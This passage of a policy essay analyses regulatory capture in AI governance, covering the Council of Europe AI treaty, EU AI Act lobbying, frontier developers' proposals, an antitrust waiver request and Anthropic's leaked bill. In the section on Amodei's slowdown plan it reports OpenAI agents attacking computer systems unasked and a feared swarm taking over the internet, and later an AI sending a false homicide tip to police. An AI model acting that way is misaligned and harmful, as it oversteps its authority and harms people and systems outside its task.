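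Drezner's theory implies that AI rules will become global if the largest markets, now including China, agree on them, and that rival standards will develop otherwise. Market size has so far helped Europe less than the theory might suggest. Chatham House reports that many governments that might have copied the EU's AI Act have turned to other approaches or to closer ties with the United States or China.

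### The Council of Europe treaty

The negotiation of the Council of Europe's AI convention is the best documented. The treaty, the declarations attached to it, and the attendance lists for the plenary meetings are all public. Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, adds interviews about what happened in the closed sessions.

The dispute was over how the treaty should apply to private companies. The United States, an observer without a vote, made clear from the start that it would accept binding rules only for public authorities and companies working on their behalf. It wanted the treaty to cover other companies only if a state opted in, while the European Commission wanted them covered unless a state opted out.

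Journalists reported the American position during the talks. In June 2023, Euractiv's *EU's AI ambitions at risk* described an American-led push to exclude companies from the treaty. According to Akin Gump's *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies*, the talks reached a stalemate in January 2024, when the United States, Canada, Israel, Japan and the United Kingdom threatened not to sign a treaty that applied to companies. Hoxtell's interviews support the account of an American-led push and name Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom as America's backers.

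Hoxtell writes that the opt-in prevailed, though the wording of Article 3 is a little stronger than "opt-in" suggests. Every party must address the risks from private companies in a way that fits the treaty's purpose, and must declare whether it will do so by applying the treaty's principles and obligations or by taking "other appropriate measures". No party can leave companies out, but a government could call very modest measures appropriate.

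Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists 21 signatories and three declarations on companies. Norway will apply the treaty's obligations to companies, the EU will do so through its AI Act, and Ukraine has chosen other measures. The five countries that reportedly threatened to stay away have all signed, but only the EU has ratified, on 15 May 2026. The treaty needs five ratifications, at least three from Council of Europe member states, so it is not yet in force.

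Putnam's theory fits this record well. Congress had passed no general law on AI, and President Biden's executive order applied mostly to federal agencies, so American negotiators could say they had no authority to promise more. The EU could give way because its AI Act would bind companies in Europe regardless of the treaty's terms. Germany, France, Spain and several other member states also cared more about attracting many signatories than about an ambitious text. In return for the concession, the EU got an American signature but no ratification.

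The evidence of capture is much weaker. Critics had a clear standard for the public interest, that the treaty should protect people from harmful AI whoever used it. CADE's *EU data watchdog expresses concerns over Council of Europe's AI treaty* reports that the EU's data protection supervisor called the weakened text a missed opportunity. But for capture, Carpenter and Moss also require action by the industry. Hoxtell found that companies gave little input because they saw early on that the treaty would create no new direct obligations for them. Meta, Microsoft and IBM were among the participants, but company attendance fell considerably after a draft appeared in July 2023. Only governments could join the group that drafted the text.

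American officials may have known what the companies wanted without being told. Lobbying in Washington may also have helped prevent a domestic law, the lack of which limited what the negotiators could agree to, and a study of the treaty talks would not detect any such influence. But Japan had no leading frontier developer and still supported the American position, so the wish to protect a national champion cannot explain the whole coalition.

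The roles were reversed on national security. American officials wanted the treaty to cover security uses of AI, partly so that governments with poor human rights records could not join without accepting limits on such uses. EU member states insisted on keeping national security out, as they had in the AI Act, and the United States gave in. This exemption may weaken the treaty as much as the flexible wording on companies does, but Hoxtell attributes it to governments' concern for their own powers. A critic who had only the final text might have blamed industry for both.

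### France, Germany and Italy on foundation models

In November 2023, when the EU was close to agreeing its AI Act, France, Germany and Italy circulated a short joint paper about foundation models, which the final Act calls general-purpose models. The three governments opposed binding rules for the models themselves and proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" instead. Developers would publish documents describing each model's capabilities and weaknesses, and would face no penalties at first. Journalists obtained the paper, but there is no comparable record of the conversations behind it.

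Two of the three governments had a national champion to consider. Mistral, founded in Paris that spring, and Aleph Alpha, based in Heidelberg, both wanted the EU to regulate uses of AI, not the underlying models. Cédric O, France's digital minister until 2022, advised Mistral and owned shares in it. He also knew the officials, which makes his role the most direct known link between a developer and a government's position in any of these negotiations.

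That link makes influence plausible but does not prove it. French and German ministers also feared that Europe would fall further behind the United States, and they could have reached the same conclusion without Mistral's advice. Italy signed although it had no comparable developer.

France and Germany succeeded only in part in weakening the Act's requirements for foundation models, although Chatham House states that their lobbying was successful. The agreement of December 2023 imposed binding duties backed by fines, which the three governments had opposed. It also let developers use a code of practice to show that they complied, an arrangement that resembled what the governments had asked for. The strictest duties applied only above the threshold of 10²⁵ operations. At the time, probably only OpenAI's GPT-4 and perhaps Google's Gemini exceeded it, so Mistral escaped those duties for the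 moment. But the threshold may not have been a concession to France, because negotiators had been discussing stricter rules for the largest models before the joint paper appeared.

Milder rules for all models would have helped American developers too. A government that opposes a common rule to protect its national champion also helps the champion's foreign competitors, whether or not it means to. In February 2024, Microsoft announced a partnership with Mistral and a small investment in it. Members of the European Parliament who had heard Mistral described as Europe's independent alternative complained that they had been misled.

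### American pressure on European rules

Much of the American pressure on European digital rules in 2025 was public. In Paris that February, Vice President JD Vance warned European leaders that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry. Later that month, President Trump signed a memorandum threatening tariffs in response to foreign taxes and rules that burdened American technology companies. In December, the US trade representative threatened to retaliate against European service companies and named several, including Mistral and SAP. The State Department also barred Thierry Breton, the former commissioner who oversaw the EU's digital laws, from entering the United States.

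Less of this pressure concerned AI directly. The public threats were mainly about digital services taxes and the EU's laws on online platforms and digital markets, which matter most to companies such as Google, Meta and Apple. However, press reports in April 2025 described a letter in which the American mission to the EU objected to the draft code of practice for general-purpose AI models.

In February 2025 the European Commission announced it would withdraw a proposed directive on liability for harm caused by AI, and in November it proposed postponing the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. Chatham House attributes Europe's move away from safety to industry pressure, fear of an American backlash and anxiety about growth, but does not separate their effects.

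The effects of American and European pressure on the AI Act would be difficult to separate. In July 2025 the heads of dozens of European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked the EU to suspend major parts of the Act for two years. American officials therefore had allies inside Europe, as foreign governments had allies inside the countries they were negotiating with at Bonn in 1978. Delays to the technical standards gave the Commission another reason to postpone the Act's duties.

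The choice of which duties to postpone is some evidence against the idea that the United States dictated the change on behalf of its frontier developers. Those developers have more at stake in the rules on general-purpose models, which took effect on schedule in August 2025. The postponement offered more to companies, many of them European, that build AI into products or use it for purposes such as hiring. The United States may still have influenced how strictly the Commission will enforce the remaining rules, but only later decisions would show this.

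### The lunch at Évian and OpenAI's paper

On 17 June 2026, the last day of the G7 summit at Évian in France, leaders had a private lunch with the heads of several AI companies. According to PYMNTS's *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition to Set AI Rules* (2026), the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind called for a coalition led by the United States, but the evidence for that summary is uneven.

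An unnamed source told CNBC that Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted countries to cooperate on controlled access to frontier models and on trade in chips, and to exclude China. The source said Amodei also wanted joint work against cyberattacks and bioterrorism. CNBC's sources said Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney agreed that the United States could lead on standards, but he declined to comment publicly.

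OpenAI told reporters that Sam Altman called for an international forum that would set accepted standards for testing and serve as "a venue for cooperation among nations". The quoted passages contain nothing about excluding China. Apart from OpenAI's briefing, nobody who attended had commented publicly by the next day. The heads of Mistral and Cohere also attended, but PYMNTS does not report what they said.

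OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, published on 21 September 2026, has a section headed "The United States should lead". Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards*, explains that the standards work would build on AI safety institutes in ten other countries and would run through the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and national industry bodies. China is not one of the ten countries. The standards would cover how to measure AI's part in developing its successors, when people must review automated research, and how to report incidents. They would not be licences, and each government would decide whether to put them into law.

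OpenAI wrote that the standards should not favour particular companies or countries. But Büthe and Mattli found that firms gain influence when they hear about a proposal early, so an American agency at the centre could give American developers an advantage even if its staff treated everyone fairly.

In *Ahead of Sam Altman's UN address, OpenAI proposes new ways to track AI misalignment*, Curi (2026) predicted that industry recommendations would heavily inform the American approach to China on AI risk. The article gives no example of a recommendation that officials had adopted. It reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng discussed warning each other of serious AI incidents the weekend before OpenAI published its paper. The governments had therefore taken up the subject before OpenAI publicly offered details, although the company could have advised officials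 privately.

Those talks also fit poorly with the coalition that Amodei reportedly wanted. Ruberry (2026), in *OpenAI calls for global US-led coalition on AI safety*, describes tentative American outreach to China that included a possible hotline. A government can still negotiate with a rival that it excludes from a coalition.

### China's proposed organisation and the ITU

China has sought its own forums, as Drezner would expect of a large power. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI cooperation organisation, and the Chinese government suggested Shanghai as its headquarters. Chinese officials presented the organisation as a way to share AI with developing countries and to prevent a few countries and companies from monopolising the technology. It could also help Alibaba, DeepSeek and other Chinese developers find users abroad. But the public record contains no sign that these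 companies asked for it, and the government has its own reasons to want diplomatic influence.

Chinese companies play a more visible role in the ITU. Its members are states, but companies can join its standards sector, attend technical meetings and submit proposals. In 2019 the Financial Times reported, citing leaked documents, that ZTE, Dahua and China Telecom were among the companies proposing ITU standards for facial recognition. ITU standards are voluntary, but developing countries often adopt them as policy because they lack the resources to write their own. A company whose products already match such a standard may find it easier to sell them in those countries.

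A company's name on a proposal is not enough to tell whether the idea came from the company or its government. China Telecom is state-owned, and Chinese industrial policy encourages companies to take part in international standards work. The government may be using the companies to promote its preferred technology, while the companies use the government's diplomatic support to win customers.

The ITU's record also shows that rival states can limit such influence. In 2019, Huawei and Chinese state bodies proposed New IP, a redesign of the internet's basic protocols. Western governments and internet engineers objected that it could give states more control over users, and the ITU did not adopt it.

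### When governments act against their developers

The US government does not always do what its AI companies want. A few days before the Évian lunch, the Trump administration cited national security in forcing Anthropic to shut down international access to its newest models, Mythos and Fable. PYMNTS reports that these export controls increased European fears of an American "kill switch" for AI.

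Given the limits, the proposal Amodei reportedly made to the G7 may also have been an attempt to soften a policy that the government had imposed on Anthropic. A coalition with agreed rules on access could have let the company serve allied countries again. The proposal may equally have reflected a sincere view about who should have powerful models, and the timing alone is not enough to tell which.

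The access limits are strong evidence that Anthropic has not captured the American government, but weaker evidence that the industry as a whole has not, because a restriction on one company can help its competitors. To judge that possibility, an investigator would need to know whether the government applied the same standard to other developers' models of similar ability, and whether any competitor asked for the restriction.

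President Trump also rejected the slowdown in AI development that several laboratory heads sought in September 2026. This case is harder to interpret because the industry was divided. Chipmakers could lose from a slowdown, as could developers trying to catch up, so the president may have sided with one part of the industry against another. Or he may have been thinking mainly of China.

Security motives may explain some government positions that suit AI companies. Chatham House argues that the United States has no incentive to constrain its AI companies through international agreements when it could regulate them at home. It adds that China cannot accept inspections that would give outsiders access to confidential model weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. Developers in both countries would probably welcome these positions.

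### Telling a captured government from one that uses its firms

As in the cross-border price example, a home government can favour its own firm without any lobbying, so agreement between the two is poor evidence of capture. Several other observations would be more useful:

| Observation | More likely if the firm has captured the government | More likely if the government is using the firm |
|---|---|---|
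| Timing | The firm asks first, and officials copy its wording | Officials choose the aim, then recruit the firm |
| Conflicts of interest | The government abandons its stated aim | The government overrules the firm |
| New political leaders | The position survives although the new leaders have different aims | The position changes with the leaders' aims |
| Similar states without a champion | They take a different position | They take the same position |

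Cases in which the government's interests conflict with the company's are the most informative. Suppose an observer initially thinks a government is equally likely to be captured by the company or to be using it. Suppose also that a captured government sides with the company in 80 percent of conflicts, and a government that uses the company does so in 20 percent. If the government overrules the company in two separate conflicts, the chance of capture falls from 50 percent to about 6 percent (0.2² ÷ (0.2² + 0.8²)). If both kinds of government would back the company whenever their interests agreed, ten such cases would not change the estimate.

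A company may also influence officials before they announce a proposal, so outsiders mainly see the conflicts it lost. Officials may treat a company differently depending on the subject. For example, national security officials could overrule Anthropic on exports while other officials accepted its advice on how to test models. The two decisions should then count as evidence about different parts of the government.

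The comparison with states that have no champion works better for some of these negotiations than for others. Italy's support for the joint paper and Japan's support for the American position on the treaty suggest that a government can favour light rules without a leading developer to protect. But a government may also take such a position to please an ally or attract investment. Chatham House thinks the United Kingdom shifted its focus from the AI regulation it had promised to securing American investment. A government's hope for investment could give foreign companies influence over it even if they never lobbied it.

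Dependence creates a similar difficulty. Segal points out in *The AI Balance of Power* that the ability to develop new models, and much of the knowledge about their strengths and weaknesses, is found mainly in the leading laboratories, which makes them indispensable partners for states. A government that needs a laboratory for its cyber defences may hesitate to impose a costly rule on it. This would be capture under Carpenter and Moss's definition only if the company deliberately used the dependence to influence the rule, for example by hinting that it would withdraw its help.

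For the Council of Europe treaty, the most useful missing documents are the American delegation's instructions and the messages companies sent to the officials who wrote those instructions. If the officials ruled out binding duties for companies before any company contacted them, that would greatly strengthen the explanation based on limited legal authority. If the instructions repeated arguments from a company's submission, that would provide the evidence of industry action that the charge of capture now lacks.

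## Company proposals: what frontier developers ask for and who gains

In 2026 the leading AI developers published detailed proposals for how governments should regulate them. The proposals help show whether these companies fit capture theory's description of a small group of firms that have a lot at stake and want the same thing. They are weaker evidence of what companies ask for in private, as a leaked bill from Anthropic showed in October.

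### Few leaders with different interests

Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, estimated in *2025: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise* (2025) that Anthropic received 40 percent of what businesses spent on access to language models, OpenAI 27 percent and Google 21 percent. American antitrust agencies measure concentration by adding the squares of market shares, and call a market highly concentrated if the total exceeds 1,800. The squares of these three shares alone add up to 2,770. In November 2026 the independent tester Artificial Analysis ranked Anthropic's best public model first and OpenAI's second.

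The companies want different things. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compares the main policy statements of five developers. The table combines its findings with the companies' other public positions on international coordination.

| Company | Control over releases | Outside audits | International coordination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A new agency could block a model that posed a significant risk of catastrophe | Yes, with assessors assigned at random | A global standards body that could slow releases, and possibly a treaty with China |
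| OpenAI | The government's existing testing centre would grow, with no stated power to stop a release | Yes, in every state law | Shared standards under American leadership |
| Google | Developers would certify their own models to an industry-funded body that the government supervises | Yearly, at first checking only whether a company followed its own process | A global pact on human control of AI |
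| Microsoft | Licences for powerful models and for the data centres that train them | As part of licensing | Signed the Paris Call |
| Meta | No review before release, but officials would see partly trained models | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

Microsoft's entries on releases and audits come from a 2023 document, so they are a poor guide to what it wants now. OpenAI's position has also changed. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Sam Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman on 30 November proposed shared limits under which developers would have to prove that their safeguards worked before building AI above the next level of ability.

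Some of these positions suit each company's place in the market. Anthropic leads and wants everyone to slow down. Meta is trying to catch up and warns that the United States could lose its lead if a release is delayed "even by a month". Nvidia sells chips to all of them and could lose orders in a slowdown. Cohere, a Canadian company that sells AI systems to banks and defence ministries, would gain little from rules designed around the largest models.

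Makers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, cannot recall a model after releasing it, so a rule that required developers to be able to withdraw a dangerous model would in effect ban their product. Google sells closed models but also publishes open ones, and in July it joined a statement endorsing open weights.

The developers come closest to agreeing on a single national set of rules. OpenAI sees state laws as a step toward a national standard. Anthropic would accept a federal law that overrides state laws if it was at least as strict as Anthropic's own proposal. One set of rules is cheaper to follow than fifty, and Moss and Carpenter expected firms to unite behind lower costs.

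### Bootleggers and Baptists

In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), the economist Bruce Yandle explained how self-interested firms and sincere campaigners end up supporting the same law. His example was American laws that closed liquor shops on Sundays. Baptists supported these laws on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sold liquor illegally, liked them because their legal competitors had to close for a day. The two groups did not have to cooperate. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for the law, and the bootleggers had money to spend on keeping it.

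Yandle's theory explains why a rule passes, not whether it is good. Congress's 1977 changes to the Clean Air Act led regulators to require scrubbers, which remove sulphur from smoke, on new coal-fired power stations, even those that burned cleaner western coal. Environmental groups supported the changes, and so did producers of dirty eastern coal, who would otherwise have lost customers. Bruce Ackerman and William Hassler argued in *Clean Coal/Dirty Air* (1981) that the policy wasted billions of dollars.

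Ten years later, governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to limit the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Scientists and environmentalists wanted the treaty. DuPont, the largest producer of the chemicals, had also come to support international limits and expected to sell the substitutes. The ozone layer is now recovering. Both rules had the backing of a company that expected to profit, but only the Montreal Protocol was a good bargain for the public.

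In *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), Marc Andreessen, whose venture capital firm invests in AI start-ups, cast safety campaigners as the Baptists and the heads of large AI companies as the bootleggers. People who sincerely value open research and easy entry for start-ups likewise oppose many of the rules that Meta and Nvidia would find expensive, so if having allies who stand to profit discredits one side, it discredits the other too.

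A better use of Yandle's story is to look for the parts of a rule that are necessary for someone's profits but not for the rule's moral purpose. The bootleggers' profits depended on selling on Sundays, and the Baptists would have been glad to see the police stop them.

### Amodei's plan to slow down

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that companies should improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. His first reason was that, since about the summer, AI had been doing much more of the work of building its successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. His second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

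Under his plan, each company would first host embedded evaluators, as Anthropic has since done with METR. Companies in democratic countries, with their governments' help, would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones.

Amodei wrote that a coordinated slowdown would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Most companies would agree to slow down only on that condition, and it would be true of a sincere plan as well as a cynical one, though a critic might read it as an admission of self-interest.

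The China policy has a more obvious commercial benefit. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Amodei proposed export controls on chips and a crackdown on distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. He also proposed a deal that would require tests before release and limit the speed of recursive self-improvement. The controls would hold back Chinese companies whose cheap models compete with Anthropic's. But the US has restricted chip exports to China since 2022 for its own security reasons, so the existence of export controls is poor evidence of Anthropic's influence.

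On 30 November, Amodei (2026) outlined a possible law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It would require risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits on self-improvement and a slower pace at the frontier. Companies would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, and the government could block training or a release. Amodei still opposed a complete halt.

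David Sacks, a venture capitalist who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, called the plan obvious regulatory capture. He argued that it would impose fixed costs that large laboratories could absorb but makers of small custom models could not. VandeHei and Allen reply that safety advocates also worry about small models, especially those that users can download and strip of their safeguards. A rule that burdens the makers of small models may be working as intended if those models are dangerous, and a sensible size threshold would exempt them if they are harmless.

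Sacks had attacked the first essay too. Hallas (2026), in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*, reports that he suggested an Anthropic researcher's resignation, which had set off the new push for reform, was "orchestrated". Bolt (2026), in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*, recounts that Sacks also asked why companies needed Washington's permission to slow down. The usual answer is that a company that slows down alone loses customers while its rivals carry on, so the danger barely decreases. Even if that is right, a company should still take the cheap precautions it can take by itself.

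Other critics distrust the proposer more than the proposal. Karpf (2026) pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. In a companion piece, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) added that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock market listing. Karpf also wrote there that bank supervisors have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties. The second essay partly answered the last objection by proposing a law.

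Carney (2026) argues in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants* that "capture" is the wrong word because the companies created the rules and so had no need to capture them. But Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture does not exclude rules that an industry drafts itself.

### The request for antitrust relief

Companies that agree among themselves to slow AI development may break US antitrust law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that restrain trade, and an agreement to improve products more slowly hurts customers much as an agreement to raise prices does. Good intentions may not protect the companies. In 1978 the US Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, even though the society argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings.

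In September, Amodei wrote that some safety conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) describes what followed. Two days later, Altman said OpenAI would not wait for an exemption, and the next day the company confirmed its joint work with Anthropic and Google. On 18 September, four consumers sued those three companies and SpaceX's AI business, SpaceXAI. The plaintiffs rely on public statements and press reports, and treat Amodei's essay as the offer and Altman's response as the acceptance. They do not allege that the safety concerns are fake.

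Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. The antitrust lawyer Evan Miller thinks they already have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests, and he describes several existing routes in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*.

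In an essay on Cohere's website, Aidan Gomez, the chief executive who calls the large developers a cartel, compares their plans to two earlier privileges. In 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission gave three credit-rating agencies official status without publishing criteria for how others could earn it, and 25 years later only three had it. In 1985 European carmakers obtained an antitrust exemption by arguing that cars were so complicated that manufacturers should control who sold and serviced them. The first comparison simplifies the history a little, because the Commission recognised other rating agencies in between, which later merged. Gomez also has a commercial interest in the outcome, though he accepts that AI needs guardrails.

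In The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026), the law professor Zephyr Teachout makes the broader charge that the companies want to escape ordinary law through immunity for collusion, a regulator of their own and a federal override of state laws. She would rely more on lawsuits by victims and state attorneys general, because investors avoid products that could bring ruinous damages and companies that captured a federal agency would still face the other enforcers. She adds that companies can share safety information without colluding.

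Liability deters too little when the possible harm is greater than a company can pay for. A company worth $1 trillion cannot pay for $10 trillion of damage, so the threat of lawsuits gives it only a tenth of the incentive it should have to prevent it. Foreign victims may also struggle to sue. These problems are reasons to have safety rules as well as liability, a combination Teachout also supports, but they do not justify immunity.

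The waiver is the kind of extra benefit that a reader who knows Yandle's story would look for. If Congress ordered every developer to wait 90 days between models, the companies would only be obeying the law and would need no agreement among themselves. A waiver would still be useful before such a law passed, or for coordination with foreign companies that the law did not cover. But a broad and permanent waiver would give the companies more than a slowdown requires.

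### The leaked bill

On 16 October, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill before Congress. Anthropic's bill would not have required evaluators to hold a licence, and it would have overridden some state laws. The government could have blocked a model only by showing a court that a catastrophic risk was imminent. Gold (2026), in *Anthropic’s leaked AI bill sparks backlash*, described Anthropic as a company known for promoting safety that was now on the defensive.

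Critics can compare the private text with the framework Anthropic published in June alongside Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*. The published framework would have let an agency block a model that posed a significant risk of catastrophic harm. The private text was weaker by this measure, because its "imminent" standard is much harder to meet. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon may do no damage for months.

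Anthropic said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. It may have softened the rest to win votes, to survive a challenge in court, or to get credit for supporting regulation without facing a strong regulator. The drafts and messages behind the bill could help show why. Because the bill did not become law, it is evidence of at most an attempt at corrosive capture.

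Legislators could compare Anthropic's proposal with a bill of their own. Representatives Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July with four cosponsors from both parties, only seven weeks after a discussion draft appeared, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. If the bill's requirements later move towards Anthropic's wording, investigators will at least be able to measure the shift.

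### How companies can keep rules weak

Rui-Jie Yew and Brian Judge (2025) describe in *Anti-Regulatory AI* how technology that companies present as protective can also reduce regulation. Some of it helps companies avoid existing law. For example, a company can use federated learning, which trains a model on users' own devices, to argue that rules about collecting personal data do not apply. Other practices help change the law. When companies publish safety evaluations, alignment methods and open models, regulators' attention shifts towards voluntary standards that the industry controls.

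Embedded evaluators could lead to weaker or stricter regulation. Anthropic's offer would have helped the industry escape a binding rule if Congress decided that the evaluators made public inspectors unnecessary, but it would have led to a stricter law if Congress made the same access compulsory. Yew and Judge identify a possible effect of such practices, but anyone alleging capture would still have to show that a rule became weaker and that the companies intended this.

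The evidence is more direct in Europe. Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (TIME), used European Commission documents to show that OpenAI had told officials in 2022 that GPT-3 was not in itself high-risk. Earlier wording of the AI Act had suggested that general-purpose systems would be treated as inherently high-risk, but the version the European Parliament approved in June 2023 did not treat them that way. Altman was calling for global regulation at the time. Microsoft and Google had also lobbied for the change, so OpenAI's own effect is uncertain. The final Act did create separate duties for general-purpose models.

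The order in which rules take effect can also weaken them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a review of an OpenAI proposal, found that OpenAI had specified the override of state laws in far more detail than the measurement methods, thresholds or institutions for assessing models. If Congress adopted such a plan as written, state laws could lapse before anyone had built the federal system meant to replace them. The difference in detail may be a drafting weakness rather than a strategy, since writing a clause that cancels state laws is much easier than inventing a reliable test for dangerous AI.

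*Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AI executives who had backed Trump's deregulation agenda later called his improvised controls worse than anything President Biden had proposed. Some companies that asked for legislation in 2026 may therefore have wanted predictable rules more than safety or a barrier to entry.

Self-regulation has not completely replaced government authority. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule*, report that Anthropic disclosed that its AI had sent a false homicide tip to Philadelphia police. The White House then declared that reporting security incidents and repairing the harm was "not optional" for companies.

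### Four tests of motive and effect

A rule that burdens only its proposer's competitors deserves suspicion, but Amodei's waiting period would clearly bind Anthropic too. It could also reduce a leading company's advantage. Suppose each model takes four months to build with help from the last, and company A is one generation ahead of company B. Without a rule, A is always ahead. With a three-month wait, each generation takes seven months. B still finishes each generation four months after A, so in every seven months A is ahead for four and level with B for three.

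It also saves both companies money, because they now build fewer than two models a year instead of three and can sell each one for longer. So a rule can hurt the leader relative to its rival and still raise the whole industry's profits. This test can't show whether the proposer is making a sacrifice or limiting competition as a cartel would, or whether it already planned to do what the rule requires.

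New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, and California's SB 53 apply their main duties only to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A duty that costs $5 million a year would take 1 percent of revenue from a company at the threshold and 0.01 percent from one that earns $50 billion. It would take 5 percent from a start-up with $100 million in revenue, but the threshold exempts companies of that size. That exemption weakens Sacks's argument against these two laws.

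Lawfare reports that start-ups dispute that such thresholds spare them higher compliance costs. They may be right if, for example, large customers demand the same paperwork from every supplier. A revenue threshold gives no relief to a challenger that grows past it, and it may exempt a rich laboratory that has a dangerous model and no sales. The threshold is also weak evidence of the developers' motives, since legislators may have added it over their objections.

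*Does the company bear costs without a law?* Amodei announced in November that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment, and that it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. He wrote that Anthropic had often given up revenue or large parts of its lead for its mission.

A sacrifice is good evidence of sincerity only if an insincere company would find it not worth making. If a favourable law were worth $10 billion to a company, the company might spend $1 billion to look responsible. The delay also appears to have had little effect. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026), estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Anthropic announced the delay eleven days after its shares began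 trading, when it had reasons to reassure both investors and regulators. However, a company that refuses to slow down alone may still be sincere, because acting alone might achieve little.

Whether independent experts want the same rule depends on the part of the plan. In AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, researchers outside the companies proposed their own domestic rules on when developers may build AI above a given level of ability. They wanted to reduce the risk of human extinction. The project's leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, left OpenAI and was prepared to lose his shares to remain free to criticise it. More than 1,000 employees of frontier companies also signed a letter in favour of pacing, but they are less independent, and many own shares.

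The antitrust exemption has less support of this kind. Teachout opposes it, and Miller questions how much of it the companies need. The safety advocates who attacked the leaked bill wanted something stronger. But independent experts can make the same mistake, or share assumptions they picked up from the companies. They may also endorse a general aim without examining the clauses that determine who profits.

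### Is the risk of capture a reason not to regulate?

In *AI safety and regulatory capture*, the philosopher Thomas Metcalf (2025) examines how far the danger of capture counts against AI safety regulation. The worry is reasonable, because if companies will probably turn a safety law to their own advantage, the public might be better off without it. Whether it would be depends on how likely capture is, how much damage a captured law would do and what would happen without the law.

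Suppose a federal AI law would be worth 70 to the public if it worked as intended, and would do harm worth 30 if companies captured it completely. If the probability of capture is *q*, the law's expected value is

70(1 − *q*) − 30*q* = 70 − 100*q*.

If the alternative is no regulation, valued at zero, the law is worth passing unless the chance of complete capture exceeds 70 percent. The case for the law would be stronger if capture were weak and left some of the benefit in place.

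If the states already have AI laws worth 40 and the federal law would override them, the federal law is worth passing only if its own value is more than 40, which requires *q* to be below 30 percent. If it left the state laws in force and the benefits simply added up, the limit would go back to 70 percent. So the risk of capture can be a good reason to reject a law that overrides other protections, but a much weaker reason to reject the same law if it leaves them in place.

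The state laws and the unregulated market are also open to capture. Companies that keep a legislature from acting have obtained a favourable policy, and ignoring this overstates the value of the alternative. The calculation for an international rule must also account for the fact that treaties are usually harder to amend than national laws. If governments could not repair a captured treaty for ten years, the harm in the example would be much greater than 30, and it would make sense to demand an expiry date or a scheduled review before signing.

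## Interviews and coded documents on influence over AI policy

Researchers have looked for signs of industry influence on AI policy in expert interviews, news reports and organisations' comments to regulators, but nobody has measured how likely capture is.

### Interviews with policy experts

Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, report on 17 interviews, including one group interview, from January and February 2024. The interviewees were a current and a former congressional staffer, five researchers, and people from ten civil society organisations, four of them European or British. Wei and colleagues did not approach anyone who worked for a developer of general-purpose models at the time.

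Each interviewee saw a list of possible channels of influence, could add to it, and said which ones mattered most in AI policy. The last column below gives the number of interviews in which experts considered each channel important. Five channels came up in three to six interviews each.

| Channel | What companies do | Example | Interviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Frame the problem or set priorities in their own favour | Telling officials to regulate the businesses that use a model, not its developer | 15 |
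| Advocacy | Deal directly with policymakers | Lobbying a legislator at a private meeting | 13 |
| Academic capture | Influence scholars who then influence officials | Paying for a university laboratory | 10 |
| Information management | Withhold or select information | Presenting a product's benefits without its risks | 9 |
| Status | Benefit from officials' respect for wealth or expertise | A legislator adopts the views of a fashionable chief executive | 7 |
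| Media capture | Influence journalists or news outlets | Paying for articles that support a policy | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | Give money to campaigns or presents to officials | A free holiday for an agency employee | 4 |
| Revolving door | Hire officials, or see their own staff enter government | Hiring a legislator's chief of staff | 3–6 |
| Relationship networks | Reach officials through people they know | Playing golf regularly with a regulator | 3–6 |
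| Group identity | Appeal to officials as members of the same group | Sending a lobbyist with the same background as the legislator | 3–6 |
| Private regulator capture | Influence auditors or standards bodies | Growing so close to an auditor that its checks become lax | 3–6 |
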